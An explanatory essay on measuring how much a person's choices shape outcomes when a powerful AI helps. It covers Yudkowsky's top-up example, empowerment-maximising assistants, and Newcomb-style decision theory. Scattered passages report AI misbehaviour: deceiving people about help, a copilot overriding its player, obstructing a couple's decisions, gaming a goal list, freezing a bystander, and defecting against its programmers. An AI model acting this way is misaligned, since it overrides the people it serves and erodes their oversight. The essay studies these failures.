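*Free to Optimize* presents the argument about the top-up as a conversation between two views. One view is that an AI that gives a flat $1 million "helped you more, but it constrained your destiny less" than one that gives just enough to reach a target. The table supports this, since the flat $1 million costs the helper 4,000 times as much as $250 but leaves the range and the slope as they would be with no helper.

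The speaker for the other view then asks what would happen if the AI gave the million because it wanted the person to end up with exactly $1,999,750. The rule would then be b(a) = 1,999,750 − a. Someone who earns $999,750 still receives $1,000,000, but earning any other amount up to that target would have left her total unchanged. The first speaker finds this alarming because it seems to make the value of a gift depend on the detailed thinking of whoever gives it. A reader replied that we don't need to know what the AI was thinking, only what it would have done if the person had worked more or less. That seems right, since two helpers with different motives but the same response rule leave her with the same influence over her total.

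The conclusion about the flat million holds for dollars, but it is weaker for someone who thinks in proportions, for whom doubling $10,000 matters as much as doubling $100,000. With the $250 gift, working takes her from $250 to $1,000,000, which is about twelve doublings. With the flat million, working takes her from $1,000,000 to $1,999,750, which is about one doubling. The half-payment also leaves her about one doubling, because each of its totals is half the total under the flat million. By this standard, a gift that never varies can reduce how much depends on her choice as much as a 50 percent tax does.

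### Vetoes and floors

A second agent can also refuse the person's choice. Suppose a guardian can forbid some of her three options and make her take the $400,000 job instead. Or suppose a helper guarantees her $300,000 and otherwise does nothing.

| Response rule | Chooses $0 | Chooses $400,000 | Chooses $999,750 | Range | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of $300,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 | $999,750 | $699,750 | 1.58 |
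| Veto on earning nothing | $400,000 | $400,000 | $999,750 | $599,750 | 1 |
| Veto on the best-paid job | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | 1 |
| Veto on everything but the $400,000 job | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $0 | 0 |

Each single veto merges two outcomes into one, so the two vetoes have the same capacity. But for someone who wants money, one removes an option she would have avoided, while the other costs her $599,750. The range is also an imperfect guide, because it falls whether a rule removes the worst outcome or the best. To judge a limit, we also need to know the best result she can still reach.

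The floor seems not to reduce her capacity here only because she has a single option below it. If she could earn any multiple of $100,000 from zero to $1 million, she would have 11 possible totals without the floor and 8 with it, because all earnings up to $300,000 would leave her with the same total. Her capacity would fall from 3.46 bits to 3. Each dollar she earned above the floor would still add to her total.

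Some vetoes are unpredictable. Suppose a withdrawal from a joint account needs two signatures, and the other owner signs half the time, at random. The agent's signature raises the chance of a withdrawal from zero to 50 percent, so the probability difference is 0.5, compared with 1 if the other owner always signed. The capacity falls further, from 1 bit to 0.32 bits.

### Two dangers of help

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky warns of two dangers in help from someone far more capable than the people being helped. The help can be so strong that it removes the link between what people choose and what they get, and it can seem so reliable that they stop making an effort.

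Human helpers seldom entirely remove the link between a person's choices and her future, because they can't foresee or control enough. They leave what Yudkowsky calls slack, parts of the future that the person can still arrange for herself. Relying too much on help is a more familiar problem. Yudkowsky mentions children with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund, some of whom never learn to do much, though others turn out well, which he attributes partly to genes.

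A top-up brings both dangers, since people whose earnings would fall below the target gain no money by working. The flat million brings only reliance. Someone who receives it and then gives up work still has a slope of 1, and has steered herself towards leisure. Her influence shows no loss on the day she stops, but a loss may come later. If no one would hire her for the best-paid job after ten years without work, her range would have shrunk from $999,750 to $400,000 and her capacity from 1.58 bits to 1, even though the gift never varied.

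*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI chatbots, raises a similar concern that optimising an assistant for users' short-term satisfaction may undermine their long-term empowerment. The paper suggests training on users' long-term outcomes instead, or having the assistant check in with them periodically. It also predicts that AI assistants will greatly empower people in many cases.

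People rely on help because they believe it will come, so a helper might try to prevent reliance by pretending that it won't. Yudkowsky doubts that this works, citing Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US central bank before and during the 2008 financial crisis. A very intelligent AI might deceive people more successfully, but he objects to that too, because people want to steer their own lives and not merely believe that they do, just as they want to be loved by a person and not by a convincing puppet. He is also reluctant to alter people so that they keep trying when they know help is available, and would rather change their environment first.

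### Rules in place of rescue

Yudkowsky's own proposal draws on the law. Courts in many countries follow their earlier decisions, a principle known as *stare decisis*, mainly because this makes the law predictable, so that people can sign contracts and make plans. Physical laws are useful for the same reason. People pray to gods for exceptions, but engineers building an aeroplane learn how gravity works and use that knowledge. A powerful helper could therefore give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to understand, and then leave them to live by those rules. Yudkowsky offers this as a minimum that any other proposal ought to match.

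Stable rules alone would not protect people's influence over their own futures. "Everyone who has less than $1,000,000 gets the difference" is stable and easy to understand, but under it every choice that would have left a person with less than $1,000,000 leaves them with exactly that amount. The advantage of deciding rules in advance is that the helper can choose how steeply its payments fall as a person's earnings rise. A helper who decides case by case, and who cares how each case ends, will tend to give more to people who have less, so its payments will fall as earnings rise even if it never meant to adopt such a policy. Economists call a version of this problem the Samaritan's dilemma.

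Predictability also matters because an agent must be able to foresee the effects of its choices in order to steer. An applicant's unemployment benefit may depend on her behaviour whether the office uses a published formula or an official decides each week what she deserves. But she can work out how her behaviour affects her payments only if the office uses the formula.

A reader objected that rules good enough to make life better for everyone might have to be so complicated that they amounted to an alien mind. Yudkowsky answered that judges also reason in complicated ways, yet we can predict them because we reason similarly, so rules need only be simple *for us*. He says modern legal systems fail that standard because nobody can know all the regulations. He suggests that a person should be able to read the whole law in a month.

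He says little about how fixed rules harm the people who do badly under them. With the gift of $250, someone who earns nothing has $250 to live on for the year. If she earned nothing because she was ill, her poverty isn't the result of her choice, and leaving her poor doesn't increase her influence. The obvious remedy is to pay people for being ill rather than for earning little, which leaves the slope at 1 for everyone who is well. But the helper must then be able to tell illness from idleness. When it can't, it has to leave some sick people with $250 or weaken the link between work and income for everybody.

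Failure can also destroy later choices. Suppose the person faces the same three options this year and next, but a year with no income ruins her, so she can earn nothing the next. Counting each year's total separately, she has 3 possible second years after either job and only 1 after ruin, which makes 7 possible histories, or 2.81 bits. A floor of $300,000 that keeps her solvent raises this to 9 histories, or 3.17 bits. The floor makes her income depend less on her in any one year, but it gives her more futures to choose from over two years. This is a good reason to block ruin, serious injury and death, even if one accepts everything Yudkowsky says about meddling, but a much weaker reason to stop someone from making an ordinary mistake.

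### Assistants that try to increase a person's influence

Most designs for AI assistants have the assistant work out what a person wants and help bring it about. Since 2020, several groups have tried assistants that instead act to increase the person's empowerment (the capacity of the channel from her actions to later states) without guessing her goal.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, illustrate the idea with a robot that controls four doors. One is too small for the person to get through, and two of the others lead to the same place. A robot that guesses her destination may open the wrong door. A robot that maximises her empowerment opens enough doors to give her every distinct destination and gains nothing by opening the rest. Their training objective is

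R = R<sub>original</sub> + c × (the person's empowerment)

R<sub>original</sub> covers whatever else the assistant should do, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much empowerment counts.

They first tested this in a simulated grid where heavy blocks trapped a person trying to reach a goal. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. To estimate empowerment, it simulated 1,000 random sequences of moves and took the logarithm of the number of different end positions. These were the results over 100 trials with the person boxed in at the centre.

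| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that inferred goals sometimes put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so it never moved the block. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would have moved it, because the block restricted where she could go. But the empowerment assistant was slower than one with a short and accurate list of goals, because it spent time opening routes that she didn't need.

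Du and colleagues also tested 20 people on a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot that couldn't see the flags shared the controls. Players landed successfully 17 percent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 percent of the time with one that also received a bonus for empowerment, which had learned to steady the craft. Players agreed more strongly that the second copilot made parts of the task easier, but the difference in how much control they felt was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions.

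Calculating true empowerment was too slow for a live game, so the copilot simulated ten random flights and used the spread of their end positions as a substitute. This works only if chance disturbances are about the same everywhere, as the researchers acknowledge. In a game with gusts of wind, a windy spot would scatter the flights and so score well, although the player would have less control there. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which kept her from landing, because a craft in the air has more places it can go than one on the ground.

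### Estimating influence from behaviour

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced simulated random moves with a measure that an assistant can learn from experience. *Effective empowerment* is the mutual information between what the person actually does and what happens later. It leaves out the search for the best mixture of actions that ordinary empowerment requires. To estimate it, the assistant learns two predictions of the future, one that takes account of the person's latest action and one that doesn't. Its reward for each moment is

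log P(future | situation, both agents' actions) − log P(future | situation, assistant's action)

For example, if a particular future has a probability of 80 percent given the person's action and 20 percent without that information, the difference is log<sub>2</sub>(80/20), or 2 bits. The assistant tries to bring about situations where this difference is large on average, now and later.

They tested it in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, using a program that imitated human players instead of real people. In three kitchens, the team scored 72, 91 and 8.4 with the new method, 59, 69 and 6.0 with an assistant that moved at random, and 37, 5 and 5.7 with the method from *AvE*. The new method did best in every kitchen, but the older one was no better than random moves and sometimes far worse.

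Effective empowerment is easier to estimate because it is based on watching what the person does, but for the same reason it is too low for people with settled habits. It can also be too high when the person has a goal that the assistant can't see. Suppose a hiker wears blue boots when she plans to visit the lake and red boots when she plans to visit the summit. Her boots predict where she will be at noon, but she could have reached either place in either pair.

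Myers and colleagues prove that effective empowerment sets a minimum on how well the person does on average, but only under strong assumptions. She must be able to reach every state of the world eventually, the assistant must look far ahead, and her possible goals must be spread evenly over all those states. Real goals aren't spread evenly, and some narrow a person's options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child and will then have fewer places to go on holiday, so an assistant that maximised their empowerment would have a reason to obstruct their decision.

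### Leaving the important choices to the person

A programmer who accepts a long suggestion from a coding assistant often has to spend time fixing the one part it got wrong. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained language models to stop before that part. They reason that the assistant should write only the predictable text, which carries little information about what the programmer will do next and so gives her little influence when she writes it herself.

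To find where the assistant should stop writing, the method takes an existing program, cuts it at a random point, and has a language model estimate the probability of each word that follows. Without any ratings from users, the assistant learns to supply the longest continuation whose overall probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 95, 90, 95 and 30 percent. The first three together have a probability of 81 percent, and all four have 24 percent. With a threshold of 80 percent, the assistant learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

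In a double-blind study, 18 people each worked on a programming problem with two assistants. One had been trained this way, and the other was untrained and limited to suggestions of at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words).

| | Trained to empower | Untrained, capped |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 14 | 4 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
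| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Participants accepted a larger share of the trained assistant's suggestions, but it made far fewer, so they probably accepted fewer in total, about 17 per participant compared with 21. They may have preferred it simply because it interrupted them less and gave them less to read. An untrained assistant with equally short and rare suggestions would have been a better comparison. The threshold in this study was loose, at about 6 percent, so the assistant did more than complete what was already obvious.

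With language models acting as the programmer, the training raised the solve rate on difficult problems by an average of 192 percent over a conventionally trained baseline. All the problems came from programming competitions, and Ellis and colleagues say ordinary code may need a better estimate of what is predictable.

Their argument rules out a high effective empowerment score for predictable text, but unpredictable text can still be trivial. The name a programmer gives to a variable, for example, is hard to guess and usually makes no difference to what the program does. A predictable line may also matter a great deal. Nearly every programmer checks for division by zero, and a program without the check may crash. The programmer keeps her influence over such lines because she can reject the assistant's suggestion and type something else, but this only helps her if she reads the suggestion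 before accepting it.

### Influence over what?

An assistant that counted only bits would reject the top-up, but it would have no preference between a gift of $250 and a gift of $1,000,000 unless it looked far enough ahead to see what the money could buy. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, relate empowerment to attaining goals through *goal revelation*, the amount an onlooker could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. They prove that goal revelation can never exceed the person's empowerment, and that being able to attain many goals guarantees a certain amount of it. A person can still have high empowerment with little goal revelation, or high goal revelation while being able to attain few goals.

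The four rooms illustrate both failures. Suppose a person wants to be in one of the rooms, each equally likely, and has one attempt.

| Arrangement | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Goals she could attain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four doors with correct labels | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 of 4 |
| Four doors with the labels secretly moved along by one | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 of 4 |
| One open door and a choice of 1,024 paint colours | 10 bits | 0 bits | 1 of 4 |

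Empowerment is again higher with the paint. An assistant that maximised revelation could not distinguish the correct labels from the wrong ones, because an onlooker who knew about the swap could still tell which room she had wanted. In simulations of random one-step environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that the measures were correlated but agreed on the best situation only about half the time.

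Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore build their measure from goals. For each goal a person might have, they take the probability C that she would attain it if she tried, with a discount for delay. Her power is

I = log<sub>2</sub> Σ C<sup>ζ</sup>

The sum is over all her possible goals, and ζ is a number greater than 1 that gives extra weight to reliability. If she can attain any of k goals with certainty, her power is log<sub>2</sub> k. The AI needs a model of how she would behave if she had each goal, but it doesn't need to know which one she has. The model lets the measure account for her mistakes and for what she doesn't know.

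Heitzig and Potham suggest that 2 is a natural value for ζ. In Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz's experiment, a room with four certain squares had the same empowerment as a room with eight squares that a player could each reach only half the time. With ζ = 2, the first room still has 2 bits of power, but the second has only log<sub>2</sub>(8 × ¼), or 1 bit. Yet most of the participants who weighed certainty against possibility leaned towards possibility, so many people apparently don't share the preference for reliability that Heitzig and Potham present as an axiom.

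Replacing states with goals also shifts the problem of description from the states to the list of goals. If the list includes "a wall in colour 1", "a wall in colour 2" and so on, the 1,024 colours count again, because the formula treats all goals alike. Somebody has to decide which goals belong on the list, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that an AI with this kind of objective could game that choice.

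### When helping one person restricts another

Increasing one person's influence can reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that runs a manager's calendar. It keeps reserving the few good meeting rooms, so her colleagues can't arrange their own work. The assistant needn't intend this or even know about her colleagues.

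They simulated a five-by-five grid with a user, a bystander, some movable boxes and an assistant that served only the user. They generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. An assistant "disempowers" the bystander if the bystander's actions have less effect on later states than they would with an assistant that acts at random. The table shows the share of layouts in which this happened.

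| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The most capable assistants differed most. When they could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time, those that inferred the user's goal froze it whenever it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues think these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment already assumed the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to interfere.

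The lower figures are harder to interpret. By the paper's definition, any decrease counts, however small, so an assistant with no consistent effect on the bystander could still score near 50 percent. The definition also compares the assistant with one that acts randomly. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant didn't move the box because doing so wouldn't help the user. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident, even though the bystander would have lost nothing compared with having no assistant.

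One remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this, with equal weights, on 106 layouts where serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment increased in 52 percent of the layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. Yang and colleagues add that there is no agreed way to choose the weights.

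Heitzig and Potham propose a formula that gives more weight to people with little power. If I<sub>h</sub> is the power of person h, the power of the whole group is

P = −log<sub>2</sub> Σ 2<sup>−ξI<sub>h</sub></sup>

where the sum is over everyone affected and ξ is a positive number. Take ξ to be 1 and suppose two people have 4 bits between them. If each has 2 bits, P is 1. If one has 3 and the other has 1, P is 0.68, and if one has all 4, it is −0.09. A plain sum would rate all three the same. Under this formula, no increase in the stronger person's power could raise P above zero while the other person had none, so an AI that maximised P would have to attend to the bystander in the corner. Heitzig and Potham argue from simple hypothetical cases that such an AI would also follow instructions, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes, but they leave testing the idea to a companion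 paper.

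## Which counterfactual counts when the other agent predicts the choice

If a helper tops up a person's earnings after seeing them, it is fairly clear that the helper would have paid more had she earned less. The AI in Yudkowsky's example pays in advance. It forecasts that she will earn $999,750, gives her $250 and leaves before she starts the year's work. If she had done nothing instead, she would have had $250 if we hold the payment fixed, or $1,000,000 if we assume the AI would have forecast that too.

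*Free to Optimize* gives each answer to a different speaker. The first points out that the AI had already left, so an idle year would have left her with $250. The second replies that the AI would have foreseen an idle year and paid her $1,000,000, and defends this by saying "I one-box on Newcomb's Problem", a puzzle that has divided decision theorists since 1969.

### One model, two interventions

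Let K be the amount that the person's way of making decisions leads her to earn. The AI has studied her mind, so K fixes both its forecast F and her actual earnings A. G is the gift and T is her total:

F := K

G := 1,000,000 − F

A := K

T := G + A

Both speakers can accept these equations. They disagree about which variable to change when we imagine that she had chosen differently.

| | What happened | First speaker: do(A = 0) | Second speaker: do(K = 0) |
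|---|---|---|---|
| Decision, K | $999,750 | $999,750 | $0 |
| Forecast, F | $999,750 | $999,750 | $0 |
| Gift, G | $250 | $250 | $1,000,000 |
| Earnings, A | $999,750 | $0 | $0 |
| Total, T | $1,000,000 | $250 | $1,000,000 |

The first intervention cuts the link between her decision and her work but leaves the forecast unchanged. For her, the top-up is then equivalent to a fixed gift of $250, and the slope is 1. The second intervention changes the decision at its source, so the forecast changes too, and the slope is 0, as it would be if the AI had waited to see what she earned. Both columns are calculated correctly, and which slope applies depends on whether "her choice" means A or K.

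### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version in which a clear box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99 percent of the time has already decided what to put in the opaque box. She put the million in it if she expected the player to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the player to take both.

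| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the predictor has done. Yet most people who take both leave with $1,000, while most who take one leave with $1,000,000. The top-up case has the same form, where an idle year corresponds to taking one box.

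| | AI expected idleness, gave $1,000,000 | AI expected work, gave $250 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $1,000,000 | $250 |
| Work | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 |

Working adds $999,750 whatever the AI has given. But if the AI always forecasts correctly, only the top left and bottom right results happen, and here they are the same.

*Causal decision theory*, which recommended Bet 1 in Ahmed's case, holds fixed everything that the choice doesn't cause. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) expresses this as an intervention on the action. If the opaque box has a probability p of being full, taking it alone is worth $1,000,000 × p on average. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so causal theorists take both. In the top-up case they set A, and agree with the first speaker.

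According to *evidential decision theory*, an agent should choose the option that would be the best news. Someone who learned that she had taken one box would expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, but only $11,000 if she learned that she had taken both. In the top-up case, news that the person had done nothing all year would be strong evidence that the AI had paid $1,000,000, so evidential theorists agree with the second speaker, at least until the person sees the gift. Once she has read a bank statement showing $250, news that she then did nothing would mean a total of $250, so evidential theorists switch to the opposing view.

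*Functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed from Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory, treats a choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function, the agent's decision procedure. "What if I had chosen otherwise?" means "What if that function had given a different output?" A predictor that relied on an accurate model of the function would then have predicted a different choice. Functional decision theorists take one box, and in the top-up case they set K.

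They can go on setting K even after she has seen the $250. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this reasoning with the case of a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver who detects lies with 99 percent accuracy will take her to town only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. Once she is in town, causal and evidential theorists advise her to keep the money. The driver can tell that people who follow this advice won't pay and leaves them in the desert. Functional theorists pay, and nearly always get the ride. By the same reasoning, someone holding $250 would say that if she were someone who did nothing on receiving $250, the AI would have given her $1,000,000. She has to suppose that she doesn't have the money she is already holding, which many people find hard to accept.

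| Theory | Total after an idle year, judged before she sees the gift | Judged after she sees $250 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Whatever the AI has already paid, in fact $250 | $250 |
| Evidential | $1,000,000 | $250 |
| Functional | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The usual argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up rich. Causal theorists answer that the predictor is rewarding irrationality, as if she paid people to believe that the sky is green. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor doesn't care how people reach their decisions, only which boxes she expects them to take, and anyone can choose to take one. In the top-up case, workers and idlers both end up with $1,000,000, so the argument from riches favours neither side unless the agent also values a year off. This makes the case useful for measuring steering, because it separates what depends on the agent from which theory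 makes people richer.

### A forecast that is right 90 percent of the time

Suppose the person either works and earns $999,750 or does nothing, and the AI forecasts each choice correctly 90 percent of the time. On the first speaker's reading, the AI's accuracy makes no difference, because the gift is already in her account and working adds $999,750 to it.

The second speaker's answer does change. If she works, she has a 90 percent chance of $1,000,000 and a 10 percent chance of $1,999,750, which she gets if the AI wrongly expects her to be idle. If she does nothing, she has a 90 percent chance of $1,000,000 and a 10 percent chance of $250. On average she ends up with $1,099,975 if she works and $900,025 if she doesn't, so $199,950 depends on her choice.

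| Accuracy | Chance of at least $1,000,000 if idle | Average gain from working, second reading | Gain from working, first reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $0 | $999,750 |
| 99% | 99% | $19,995 | $999,750 |
| 90% | 90% | $199,950 | $999,750 |
| 75% | 75% | $499,875 | $999,750 |
| 50% | 50% | $999,750 | $999,750 |

A forecaster who is right 90 percent of the time about two options is as accurate as one who tracks the decision 80 percent of the time and tosses a coin otherwise. In the 80 percent, the gift cancels out whatever she does. In the other 20 percent, every dollar she earns is an extra dollar, so on average her choice makes a difference of a fifth of $999,750, or $199,950. This forecast therefore leaves her a fifth of the influence she would otherwise have had over the money, and a tenth of the influence she would have had over whether she becomes a millionaire, so the second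 speaker shouldn't say that an imperfect forecast leaves her none.

Newcomb's problem is much less sensitive to the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, the evidential and functional calculations value taking one box at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000. Taking one box is worth more as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

Imperfect prediction also matters outside puzzles about boxes. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI system in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict with 90 percent accuracy whether it will cooperate. Suppose each side gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the programmers make the same choice as the system 90 percent of the time, cooperating averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for the system and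 defecting averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. A causal theorist holds the programmers' choice fixed and defects, because defecting adds 1 whichever choice they make.

However, accurate prediction weakens dependence only if the forecast would have been different for someone who chose differently. If 90 percent of people work, an AI that predicts that everybody will work is right 90 percent of the time. It gives everybody $250, and anyone who does nothing ends up with $250 on all three theories.

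### Praying for rain

Ingham and Kolodny, whose paper on persistent minorities rejects backtracking, imagine a Californian named Jones who prays for rain after breakfast on exactly the mornings when his newspaper forecasts it. Rain usually follows his prayers and seldom falls on other days. If we keep the morning as it was and take away the prayer, it rains anyway. But if we backtrack, and reason that Jones would have skipped his prayer only if the forecast had been dry, we conclude that it probably would not have rained without the prayer, which would mean that Jones has power over the weather.

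They add two cases in which the mistake would matter more. In the first, a boss threatens to fire everyone who votes for a union if the union loses the vote, so nobody votes for it. If backtracking were allowed, each worker would count as having been able to help the union win, because she would have voted for it only if the boss had made no threat, and in that case her colleagues would have voted for it too. In the second, an American football coach decides against a field goal because the wind is too strong. If backtracking were allowed, his critics could say that the kicker had the power to score, since the kicker would have attempted the goal only on a calm day.

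The second speaker in the top-up case seems to reason the same way. If she had been idle, the AI would have forecast idleness, and the gift would have been larger. The forecast has already been made when she starts work, just as the newspaper has already been printed when Jones starts praying. Anyone who rejects the inference about rain but accepts the one about the gift has to explain why the second is better.

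Yudkowsky and Soares reply with *subjunctive dependence*. Two physical systems depend subjunctively on the same function when both compute it. In their example, two calculators on opposite sides of the world both work out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure of seeing it on the other. Similarly, a predictor with an accurate model of a person's decision-making computes the same function as that person. The weather doesn't compute Jones's decision, so it would still have rained if he had read that rain was coming and decided not to pray.

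Nozick had asked one-boxers for a difference of this kind, and Yudkowsky illustrates the challenge with an example about chewing gum. People who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't, but only because a gene causes both the habit and the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89 percent of chewers die, compared with 99 percent of non-chewers. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 percent. Gum lowers the risk in both groups, so it would be foolish to refuse it, even though chewing it is evidence of having the gene. One-boxers then have to explain why it isn't just as foolish to leave $1,000 behind because of a prediction they can't change.

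Yudkowsky answers by imagining an irrevocable resolution made beforehand. A causal theorist who could bind herself to take one box before the predictor examined her would do so, because the resolution would cause the predictor to put in the million. She would have no reason to bind herself to refuse gum, since that would not change her genes. Jones likewise has no reason to vow never to pray, because the vow would not affect the rain.

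The person in the top-up case passes it. If she resolved before the AI made its forecast to do nothing all year, the AI would predict this and give her $1,000,000. If she resolved to work, it would give her $250, and she would earn the rest. So even causal theorists should say that no resolution she made before the forecast could affect whether she ends up with a million. They disagree with the second speaker only about what depends on her after the forecast. A causal theorist can still insist that a resolution made before the forecast and the work that follows are separate events, and that only the resolution affects the gift.

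This also explains how the second speaker's reading differs from ordinary backtracking. If the person had been idle for the year, the most likely reason might have been an illness in January, so under backtracking she would also have been ill. Under the functional reading, her health stays the same, and only her decision and anything that contains a computation of it change.

The functional reading has its own problem, because it asks what would have happened if a function had given a different output for the same input, which is logically impossible. If the function outputs "work", asking what would have happened if it had output "be idle" is like asking what would have happened if 6288 + 1048 had not been 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has a satisfactory account of such questions, and they call this the main drawback of their theory compared with the causal one. They point out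 that mathematicians reason sensibly about unproved claims that may turn out to be contradictions. This helps only partly, because mathematicians don't have to say what else in the world would have been different if a true theorem had been false.

### How the AI makes its forecast

The reply to the rain example applies to the top-up case only if the AI makes its forecast by modelling how the person decides. In the story it uses its knowledge of her mind and environment, which suggests that it does. But suppose it had looked only at her parents' incomes and her school reports, which happen to predict ambition well. If she had decided to be idle this year, neither would have been different, so she would have received the same gift. The forecast would then be like the gene, and the second speaker would be making Jones's mistake.

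The AI could also have *foreknowledge*. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* uses this word for knowledge of the future that is caused by the future events themselves, such as knowledge from a time traveller's report. If the AI learned of her earnings this way, her work would be a cause of the gift, even though the gift came first. Even a causal theorist would then have to accept that changing her work would change the gift. The table gives the total that each theory implies for an idle year, judged before she has seen the gift. It assumes that the AI is reliable and would in fact have expected her to work.

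| What the forecast comes from | Causal | Functional | Evidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| School reports and family background | $250 | $250 | $1,000,000 |
| A model of her decision-making | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| News that her earnings themselves caused | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

(The evidential answer in the first row assumes that she doesn't already know what her background suggests. If she does, her idleness tells her nothing new about the gift.)

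The causal and functional readings therefore disagree only in the middle row, and real forecasts may not fit any single row. Someone who predicts that a friend of thirty years will work is partly imagining how she thinks and partly remembering what she usually does. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition covers two systems that compute the same function, but it gives little help in deciding whether a rough impression of a person counts as computing the same function she does.

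A year's income also depends on thousands of decisions, and on customers, illness and luck. An AI might accurately predict her decision in January to look for work but fail to predict an argument with a client in June. How she handled the argument could then raise or lower her total on either reading, because no forecast had allowed for it. To leave her total entirely independent of her, the AI would have to foresee everything she did that affected it.

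Finally, the AI has to model the decision she actually makes. Yudkowsky's AI forecasts what she would earn without a gift, but she decides after receiving one. The difference hardly matters when the gift is $250, and he stipulates that she works as she would have anyway. With a larger gift, it could matter a lot. If the AI forecast earnings of $100,000, it would pay her $900,000, and she might retire immediately with less than the $1 million the AI was aiming for.

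### Two illusions

Causal theorists explain why the other reading is tempting. Gallow describes a choice between two boxes, Lefty and Righty, that always contain the same amount. Each holds $100 if a reliable predictor expected the player to take Lefty, and $10 if the predictor expected Righty. Most people feel they ought to take Lefty. But a friend who could see inside would say that the choice makes no difference, and would be dismayed if the player paid $90 to take Lefty. Gallow calls the preference for Lefty an illusion of control. The player controls what she has reason to believe about the money, and mistakes this for control over the money.

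The opposite mistake is closer to the top-up case. A fairy godmother has left a cake in either Aleppo or Damascus, whichever she predicted the traveller would visit, and she is almost never wrong. The cake is in only one city, but the traveller expects to find it wherever he goes, so he can easily conclude that his choice doesn't matter. Gallow calls this feeling a fatalistic illusion. If the traveller goes to Aleppo and finds the cake, then on the causal reading he would have found nothing in Damascus. Another of Gallow's examples is a pauper who learns from an oracle that he will survive tomorrow's battle. His chance of surviving is 90 percent with armour and 10 percent without. If he buys armour and lives, the armour very probably saved him, so it would be wrong to say that he was going to live whatever he did.

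By this account, the person in the top-up case has the fatalistic illusion. She expects to have $1 million whether she works or not, because the AI has matched its gift to her decision, and she concludes that her work makes no difference. A friend who could see that the AI had paid $250 would tell her that her work makes a difference of $999,750.

The friend is right about what can still change once the AI has paid. But Yudkowsky also lets a friend look into the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. She would always advise taking both boxes, and people who follow that advice end up with $1,000. A functional decision theorist can say that what the friend sees already reflects the person's decision, so we can't hold it fixed while changing the decision.

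One-boxers sometimes appeal to a different thought experiment, in which a player practises Newcomb's problem with play money. She chooses on a whim or changes her mind at the last second, but the opaque box is always full when she takes it alone and empty when she takes both. After enough rounds, she would feel that she could fill the box by deciding to take it alone. Some one-boxers conclude that people can control the past. They mean that her decision today settles whether the box was full or empty all along, without changing its contents, much as a choice in a deterministic world can settle a future that was never going to be otherwise.

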